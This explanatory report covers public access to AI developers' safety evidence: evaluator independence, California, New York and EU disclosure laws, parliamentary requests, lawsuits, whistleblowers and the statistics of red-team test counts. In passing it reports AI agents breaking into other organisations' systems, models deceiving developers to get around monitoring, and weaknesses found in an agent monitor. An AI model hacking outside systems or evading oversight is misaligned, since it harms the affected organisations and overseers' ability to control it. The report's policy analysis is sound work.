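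Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, it is too close to the company, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR as a whole would probably have to step aside under the independence rules for accountants, who generally can't audit someone they have lived with or dated. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some critics also attack evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

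METR's record is evidence against part of this criticism. In May it said that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, two months after Gyges wrote, it judged that the company might already have crossed its own threshold. It also complained about the redactions and reported the abandoned check on computing power. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would probably have kept quiet about some of these. Social ties could still influence which questions METR asks, and that would be much harder for readers to detect.

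The criticism about authority is harder to answer. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisors, but Anthropic gave METR its access and can end it. METR noted in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A commenter on the pilot report wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That may be less true now that Anthropic has publicly promised to host evaluators, since ending METR's access would attract attention.

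Even a critical report does not oblige a company to act. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. METR reported in October that the two had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI replied that it had patched the weaknesses that affected its live systems, but METR had not verified this when Bot Mutiny reported it.

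The usual reply to all these objections is that the public would learn less without such terms. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions in the November assessment, but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. Without METR's access, outsiders would probably have no independent estimate that included Anthropic's unreleased models, and would not know that the company had considered a check on its computing power and then dropped it.

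Companies also have reasonable worries about sharing records, because every organisation that holds a developer's secrets gives attackers another target. In two security incidents at METR in 2026, attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

This reply is a convincing argument against having no evaluators, but it doesn't justify every term. For example, METR's right to disclose redactions reveals no trade secrets, and it helps readers judge how far to rely on a conclusion. A company's option to leave a project unnoticed keeps secret only the fact that it took part. METR offered that option to get four competitors to join a process none of them had tried, and this reason gets weaker each time the process is repeated.

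### Companies that have no redactions to report

Most of these examples involve Anthropic because it has given METR access more often. METR's list of publications includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and none of any other company's. OpenAI appears on the list several times for other kinds of work, including a test of GPT-5.6 before its release. The number of redaction notices therefore mostly reflects where METR has worked, and isn't good evidence that Anthropic is the most secretive developer.

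The list contains no review of internal safety evidence at xAI, which came joint last on the transparency index. METR has reported no redactions by xAI because there was no such review to redact.

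## Which records do AI laws force companies to disclose, and to whom?

xAI doesn't have to let METR review its internal safety evidence, but it does have to obey the law in the places where it does business. California and New York have passed laws that make large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments. The European Union makes them give a regulator much of the evidence behind such summaries, but doesn't make them publish much. None of these laws entitles the public to see a transcript.

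### Who has to disclose what

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53; text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*) took effect in January 2026. It follows what *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called a "trust but verify" approach. The Act covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

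A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. The report must summarise the company's catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The definition covers only incidents to which the model contributes in certain ways, such as by helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

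Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The bill (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) repeats much of SB 53 word for word, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, charges developers for the cost of supervising them, and lets a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services write further disclosure rules. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws.

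The EU's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. Its safety duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A Code of Practice details how to meet these duties. Companies can comply in other ways, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but most of the big American developers have signed the Code. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, along with xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security.

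| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models; safety duties apply to models with systemic risk |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments with each new model | The same | Summaries of the framework and model report, but only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
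| What goes only to a regulator | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports within 15 days | The same summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | A full model report with test results and samples; incident reports within 2 to 15 days; other documents on request |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | In public summaries, to protect safeguards and commercial secrets; in the regulator's copy, only if national security law requires it |
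| Must the company keep the full version? | Yes, for five years | Yes, for five years | Yes: model documentation for ten years after release, incident records for at least five |
| Can FOI requests reach the filings? | No, they are exempt | No, they are exempt | Requests are possible, but the Commission has several grounds for refusal |
| Who enforces it | The state attorney general | The attorney general, and the new office for registration | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
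| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

New York's exemption from FOI requests appears to contain a drafting error. It covers assessments of internal use that companies file under section 1421, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. A requester could try to use the error to obtain the assessments, but a court would probably apply the exemption as the legislature evidently intended.

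### Conclusions for the public, evidence for a regulator

The two state laws require a company to publish its conclusions about a model's risks, but not the test questions, scoring rules or transcripts that led to them. Even the confidential filings are only summaries, and neither Act gives the state office a specific power to demand the underlying tests or run its own.

In the EU, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires a company to give the AI Office a model report containing all the evaluation results that bear on systemic risk. The report must explain the tasks, the scoring and how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and describe how the company decided to go ahead with the model. An official with this report could check most of what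 a reader of a system card has to take on trust.

Under both state laws, a company that redacts part of a published document must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. But a company that only has to publish a summary can leave out an awkward result without redacting anything, so it doesn't have to explain the omission. A company that does redact a document must keep the unredacted version but doesn't have to send it to anyone, so the attorney general would need an investigation or a lawsuit to get it.

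The states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This rule would prohibit an invented test result, though it would be much harder to use against an accurate but incomplete statement, like Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2".

### One failed test under each law

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and its staff begin using the model in February 2027. In March, before releasing the model, the company tests whether it can help make a biological weapon. The model gives expert-level help in 12 of 40 attempts, which is over the danger threshold in the company's framework. The company adds safeguards and repeats the test, and the model succeeds in 1 of 40 attempts. On June 1 the company, which has signed the Code of Practice,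 releases the model in the United States and the EU.

In California, the company doesn't have to tell anyone about the test in March, because nobody was hurt and so it isn't an incident. Every three months, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models, but that summary might not include a danger that comes mainly from future customers. The company can also propose a different reasonable schedule.

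The company publishes its transparency report on June 1. It could write that the model reached the company's threshold for biological risk before mitigation, and that safeguards then reduced the risk to an acceptable level. That would probably satisfy the law, although readers wouldn't learn about the 12 successes, what the tasks were or how the safeguards worked. If the company left out the March test, it might be breaking the law, because it has to summarise the assessments it made under its framework, but it could reply that the test was of an earlier version of the model.

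New Yorkers would learn the same things on the same day. The company would need the state office's agreement to change its reporting schedule, and by June the office might have adopted rules that require more.

The AI Office in Brussels should already have known for some time that the model existed, because the Act requires companies to notify it within two weeks when a model reaches the computing threshold. The notification doesn't have to include test results, which come in the model report due by the release date. The AI Office would then see the 12 out of 40, the retest, the tasks and the scoring, and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards.

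The AI Office might not see the test results by June 1. If it thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, which here means June 22. Until then, the company needs to send only an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and how the model changes the wider picture of risk. The model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before any official saw the test results.

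Five transcripts is also a small sample. If the company draws 5 of the 40 March transcripts at random, there is a 15% chance that none of them shows the model giving dangerous help. If the model had given such help in only two of the 40, the chance would be 76%. The Code partly addresses this by requiring companies to add any transcript that matters to understanding the risk, and by letting the AI Office ask for a larger random sample. The larger sample is the better check because the company decides which transcripts matter.

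The EU public might learn less than the public in California, even if the AI Office learns more. In the EU, a company has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the summary can describe the results at a high level. In practice, though, the company would probably publish one system card for everyone.

If the company abandoned the release because of the March result, it would not have to publish a transparency report or send the AI Office a model report. It could keep using the model internally, and the two state offices would receive their confidential summaries.

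### What counts as an incident

Incident reports could reveal failures that companies don't mention in their system cards, but SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Most types of incident qualify only if they involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. For example, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

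California's AI safety law did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. New York's law defines covered incidents the same way, so its 72-hour deadline would not have applied either.

The EU's Code has a wider definition of a reportable incident. Companies must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, ten days for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, they must submit a final report analyzing its causes, including the inputs and outputs that led to it. That analysis would be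 more useful to an investigator than the "short and plain statement" that the states ask for.

### The first year in California

Large developers have had to send California confidential summaries since early 2026, but the public has no official count of those summaries. The state's Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to report on incidents until January 1, 2027, and its report will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. New York's first report is due a year later.

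Ziosi and colleagues (2026) published advice on carrying out the law in *Trust but Verify* in November, when some basic questions about it were still open. They discussed which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. They defended the law as a way of producing evidence for later policy, but wrote that California would need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government received enough information about serious incidents.

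The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's AI safety law. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported in September that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and that the group could not find them for OpenAI's newest models. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for not complying with its own framework. The group needed no inside information to make the accusation, because it only had to compare OpenAI's public commitment with what it could find published. Outsiders would need inside information to check a published assessment against OpenAI's tests.

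SB 53 may also give companies a reason to promise less, because a developer with a vague framework has fewer commitments to break. The law lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). If the break-in was not a reportable incident, the state can't fine OpenAI under SB 53 for failing to report it, and would have to rely on other duties or laws.

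In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by amending it to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had previously opposed the law, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

### The EU starts asking questions

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their makers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access through the model's ordinary interface or further access, including to source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

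The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received them, but gives the date as September 1, which is when the Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). Some of the requests were about safety and others about copyright. A company that gives misleading answers risks a fine.

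The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents got into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The public can read the voluntary disclosures but will probably not see the companies' answers.

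*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act regulates models on the EU market, while companies often test models they haven't released. The Code asks signatories to manage risks during development as well, but it is voluntary. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

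The same article quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The threat gives companies a strong reason to answer the letters properly, even if the Commission never carries it out.

### Could Washington override the states?

President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that aimed to limit state regulation of AI. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes the order as part of a continuing dispute over who should govern the technology. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress could override one, or a court could find that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

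The order had not removed the state laws by autumn 2026. New York finished its Act three months after the order, AEI counted three enacted state laws in October, and Ziosi and colleagues were still advising California on how to apply its law in November.

State offices in California and New York can let developers report incidents under a federal standard that is at least as strict as the state's. New York still requires developers to send the state a copy of each report, but California does not, so it could fail to learn about incidents that developers report to the federal government.

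Executive Order 14409 creates no federal duty to disclose these records, because its testing framework is voluntary. Mills reported that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At that rate, the penalty for one violation could reach California's maximum fine of $1 million in four days.

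### The case for and against confidential filing

The main argument for keeping these filings confidential is that companies will tell a regulator more if the public can't read what they file. The EU can ask for an unredacted model report because the report stays with the AI Office, which must protect trade secrets under Article 78 of the Act. If companies had to publish the report, they would fight to shorten it and would have good reason to remove details of a successful weapons test. California's legislature justified its exemption by finding that the filings could contain information that would "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident".

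Companies may also report incidents sooner if the reports are confidential, because a company that expects headlines and lawsuits has a reason to wait until its lawyers are certain what happened. To reduce this fear, the Code states that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to the copy in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

When only the regulator sees these records, nobody outside can check the regulator's work. If the AI Office receives a transcript of a model helping with an attack, the public can't tell whether anyone read it, understood it or acted on it. This worry is reasonable. When the Code's drafting chairs finished in July 2025, they wrote that the AI Office needed far more technical staff, and supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people. California's filings go to an agency that usually handles earthquakes and wildfires,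 and only staff who need to know may read the reports on internal use.

People who understand this subject also move between the companies and the bodies that supervise them. One person who wrote the Carnegie report with Ziosi now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, and another works at Anthropic. Such moves are normal in a small field and can bring a regulator expertise it badly needs, but they make it more important for outsiders to be able to see how the regulator treats the companies.

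The argument that confidentiality encourages candour is most convincing when companies share information voluntarily, as the nuclear industry did with its safety reports. When filing is mandatory, a company can be punished for leaving something out, so the regulator depends less on the company's goodwill. But the threat of punishment works only if the regulator can detect omissions. The EU can demand more documents and test the model itself, so it has a reasonable chance of catching an omission in a confidential filing. California's office has neither power under SB 53 and receives only summaries, so confidentiality there denies the public access without giving the state much evidence.

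Most of the reasons for secrecy apply to a report's contents, not its existence. Publishing the number of filings, their dates and the companies that sent them would not help anyone build a weapon. New York will publish a list of registered developers, and its office could use its rulemaking power to publish more. The anonymised totals in California's first report may be hard to interpret. They would leave out all the cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI has published if none of those cases met the legal definition.

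## Can parliaments, courts and whistleblowers obtain what requests cannot?

The UK has no frontier AI law like California's, so British officials see a developer's test records only if the developer agrees. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic refused.

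### The committee's letters to Anthropic

Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, on November 27 and asked for an answer by December 4. He wanted either the full report or the missing material in some other form, along with the basis for each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

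White (2026) replied on the day of the deadline that Anthropic would not provide the report or the omitted information because it was highly commercially sensitive and "could accelerate other AI developers". White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. White gave the same reason for all the redactions and did not go through them one by one.

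Byrne replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne (2026) recognised the case for not publishing the material but argued that this did "not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee". As of December 5, the new deadline had not passed.

The second request is harder to refuse than the first. Anthropic says it worries that other developers would learn from the material, and the committee's eleven MPs don't develop AI. The company might still fear a leak, or that the committee would change its mind and publish the material. A Commons committee decides for itself what evidence to publish, and parliamentary privilege protects it from being sued for doing so.

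Byrne also complained that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety. The complaint is only partly fair, because anyone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly has a safety reason not to help other developers speed up. But that argument doesn't explain why MPs can't read the report in private.

### What a committee can order

Both of Byrne's letters were requests. The committee also has the power, under the Commons' Standing Order 152, to send for "persons, papers and records". Committees usually invite people first and issue an order only if they refuse. Press reports often don't distinguish between the two. In September the committee announced that it was inviting four companies to a hearing (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). The same day, *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament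 as AI fears grow* (Koopman, 2026) described the invitations as a summons. All four companies sent senior staff.

If someone defies an order, the committee can report it to the whole House, which can find them in contempt of Parliament. The House last fined anyone in 1666, and its usual punishment now is a reprimand. In 2019 it admonished the political strategist Dominic Cummings for refusing to give evidence to an inquiry into disinformation, and less than four months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser.

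An order is even weaker against a company based abroad. In its own report on AI safety, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee noted that companies in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Anthropic has staff in London, so the committee could order White to appear or produce documents. But if the only copies of the full report are on computers in the United States, White may have nothing to hand over.

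A Commons committee's power to demand documents can work on someone who has them in Britain. In November 2018 a committee investigating Facebook learned that the head of Six4Three, an American software company, was visiting London. Six4Three was suing Facebook in California and had obtained internal Facebook emails, which the court there had sealed. The committee sent an official to his hotel with an order to produce them, and he complied after being warned that he could be fined or imprisoned. The committee published about 250 pages the following month.

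A US congressional committee can subpoena most leading AI developers, which legally requires them to provide documents or testimony. Refusing to comply is a crime that carries up to a year in prison, although the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Congress can also ask a federal court to order compliance. A company can't refuse simply because a document contains trade secrets, though a committee may agree to keep them confidential.

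Enforcing a subpoena can be slow. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage, a classified advertising site, for records of how it screened adverts for sex trafficking. The company refused, the Senate voted 96 to 0 to go to court, and a judge ordered the company to comply in August 2016. The subcommittee's findings, published in January 2017, showed that Backpage had edited adverts to remove signs of crime, which contradicted its public claims about its screening. The findings came 15 months after the subpoena, and a frontier AI developer might release several models in that time.

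The bigger obstacle is usually political. The majority party controls nearly all congressional subpoenas, so a member of the minority can often only write a letter. Rep. Casar sent Anthropic such a letter about its models' attacks on real systems, and the company could decide how much to answer.

### What lawsuits bring out

Before a US civil trial, each side must give the other the relevant documents it requests, a process called discovery. A company can object that a request is too broad or too expensive to answer, but it generally can't withhold a document just because it is confidential. Discovery is therefore one of the few ways an outsider can get internal emails, drafts and raw logs from a company that doesn't want to share them.

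An outsider who obtains a company's documents through a lawsuit usually can't publish them. The judge normally signs a protective order, which limits who may read the documents and what they may do with them. The most sensitive ones may go only to the other side's outside lawyers and experts. In 1984 the US Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped The Seattle Times from publishing information it had obtained through discovery in a case where it was a defendant.

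More can come out once a party files a document in court to support an argument, because the public has a general right to read court files. A company that wants to keep the document secret must then persuade the judge to seal it. In federal courts in California, it needs "compelling reasons" if the document bears on an important motion. A trade secret can be such a reason, but embarrassment alone is not. Journalists can ask the judge to unseal documents, and most exhibits that lawyers show to a jury become public. But if the parties settle early, most of the documents never reach the court file.

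Courts can order disclosure on a large scale. In the copyright lawsuits that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ruled in November 2025 that the company must hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and lost. These were ordinary users' chats, not safety tests, but the ruling suggests that a large number of transcripts doesn't prevent a court from ordering their disclosure. The publishers' lawyers and experts can search the conversations for signs of copying, but the public can't read them.

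Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows what can become public when a case goes to trial. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued in 2024, accusing its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. By the time the case went to trial in 2026, court filings had revealed private notes from 2017 by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, about turning the nonprofit into a business. The filings also included sworn testimony by Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, about a 52-page memo he wrote for the board accusing Sam Altman, the chief executive, of a pattern of lying.

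These records help outsiders judge how far to trust OpenAI's leaders, but they don't include transcripts of safety tests. Musk's claims were about promises, money and control of the company, so his lawyers had little reason to ask whether a particular evaluation was sound.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in is more likely to produce test records, because it is about safeguards. To prove that the attack was foreseeable, the state's lawyers would want the agents' transcripts, the settings meant to isolate the agents, and any warnings from staff. As of early December the case was less than three weeks old, so any disclosures from discovery were probably months away. OpenAI will have a good argument for sealing some of the records, such as those that describe working attack methods.

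Some of those warnings may already be known. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported in September that two employees had emailed top executives about security months before the agents' attacks. Executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. OpenAI's own account of the break-in can describe what the agents did, but the emails help show whether the company should have expected it.

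### Employees and their contracts

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Whistleblower laws gave them little help because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories involved no illegal act.

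Kokotajlo soon showed that an employee can reveal what a system card would not. He told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India, through its search engine Bing, without first getting approval from a safety board that it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this, but after the article appeared, it said it had investigated further and found that a small test had taken place without the board's prior review. Until Microsoft checked its own records, the journalists had only Kokotajlo's word.

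California's SB 53 now protects some of these employees. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger that results from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them from reporting it. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the "catastrophic" threshold is too high. But the law also protects employees who report violations of SB 53 itself, which forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who knows that a test result in a system card is false could therefore report it without having to show that anyone is in danger.

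Two other limits on SB 53's protections matter more for what the public can learn. The protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another role who comes across an alarming log has to rely on more general laws. They also apply only to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, so they don't cover an employee who gives the same log to a journalist.

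The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, goes further. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and a contract can't waive its protections. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for instance if they reported the breach to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action within three months (six in some cases), or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. But most frontier developers' staff work in the United States, where a European court would struggle to help someone who lost their job.

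No US federal law specifically protects AI employees. Six senators, three from each party, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025 and sent it to the Senate's health and labour committee. Legisletter's tracking page for the bill, *S. 1792*, showed no further action by June 2026. That month two of the sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

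The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, points out that the protection depends on the company having failed to respond appropriately to the danger, so a company could argue that its response was good enough. Employees could report to regulators, law enforcement or any member of Congress. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force disputes into private arbitration, which would let more cases reach open court.

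Legal protection doesn't remove all the pressure to stay quiet. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreigners whose employers sponsor their visas, so losing a job can mean having to leave the country. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) adds that some state laws may not protect safety researchers when they raise risks as a routine part of their work.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

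In October 2026 news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that they had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

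The researchers say OpenAI fired them on pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the company's investigation file and the messages in question, which are the sort of records that discovery could produce if the researchers sued.

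SB 53 might not protect the three safety researchers OpenAI fired, even if they acted for good reasons, because its list of protected recipients does not include outside safety organisations. In an open letter quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the three wrote that the company's messages about the dismissals had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak". If so, this would also affect evaluators such as METR, which rely on staff to answer questions frankly and point out which records are worth reading.

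### How the routes compare

| Route | Typical speed | What it can reach | What the public usually sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons committee | A week or two for a reply to a letter | People and papers in the UK, and whatever a foreign company volunteers | Letters and hearings, plus any records the committee obtains and publishes |
| US congressional subpoena | Weeks if the company complies, more than a year if it fights | Almost any relevant record held by a company in the United States | Whatever the committee publishes |
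| Lawsuit | Often more than a year | Emails, drafts and logs relevant to the dispute | Unsealed court filings and trial exhibits |
| Employee disclosure | Days, once the employee decides to act | Only what that person has seen or kept | Usually a news story, seldom the records behind it |

Employees are the fastest route, but they often leave the public with an allegation that only the company can confirm. Lawsuits and subpoenas can produce the documents to settle it, but someone has to know what to ask for. Because of the Times' report, California's lawyers can now ask OpenAI for two employees' emails to named executives. OpenAI would find it much harder to resist that request as too broad than a request for every record about security.

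## How much can an outsider check from the public record?

Most people who want to check a safety claim have no subpoena power and no whistleblower to ask, so they rely on the system card, any outside reviews, and the released model, which they may be able to use. How much they can conclude from these depends on facts that companies often omit, such as how many times the company ran a test and how many other tests it tried.

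### How many runs were there?

Suppose a company writes that its model produced no harmful answers in a test. If the model fails in a share p of runs, and each run is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how high p could be before a clean result became a 5% fluke. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A model that passes all 50 of its test runs could still plausibly have a failure rate as high as 5.8%, or about one run in 17. If it passes all 300 of 300 runs, that upper limit is about 1%. Dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same figures.

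| Runs with no failures | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Harmful answers per 100,000 such requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 5,800 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 570 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 140 |

The company's sentence would be true in all four rows, so a reader who doesn't know the number of runs can't tell which row applies.

The last two rows are the sizes of real test sets reviewed in Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The set of 520 is AdvBench, a widely used collection of adversarial prompts, and the set of 2,100 was the largest of the eight in the review. Kaur defends such tests against critics who consider them almost worthless. A model that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure, and seven of the eight sets are at least that large. But a model that fails once in a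 thousand attempts would get through all of AdvBench 59% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts. For a failure rate of one in 100,000, it would take about 300,000 prompts, more than Kaur considers feasible. The rarest failures may include the most catastrophic ones, though Kaur notes that nobody has good measurements of how rare those are.

The number of prompts can also overstate the amount of evidence. Test writers often produce many variants of one template, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. If a test has 300 prompts in groups of 25 similar ones, and results within each group have a modest correlation of 0.1, the test provides roughly as much information as 88 independent prompts.

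Even a company that publishes exact counts can leave readers unsure what it counted. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the card didn't say how many of those were harmful. Kaur points out that the failure rate per response matters more to users, because they receive responses, and that readers can't calculate it from the card. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

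A skilled attacker who adapts to the model's answers can get more evidence from fewer attempts than a fixed list of prompts can. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is safe go up ninefold. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence about a failure that occurs once in a thousand prompts. But a campaign that succeeds against nearly every model, or hardly any, reveals little about whether the new model is safe. To interpret a failed attack, readers need to know how often the same attack works on a model known to be dangerous. Kaur writes that companies routinely build such comparison models but almost never report how often the attacks succeed against them.

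### How many tests were there?

A company may also run several tests and publish only one. Suppose a safe model passes a certain test 95% of the time and an unsafe model passes it 20% of the time. A reader who has no idea which kind the company has starts with even odds.

In a hypothetical group of 200 models, half are safe. Each company runs one test that it chose in advance, and 95 of the safe models and 20 of the unsafe ones pass. Since 95 of the 115 passing models are safe, a published pass should raise a reader's confidence that a model is safe from 50% to 83%.

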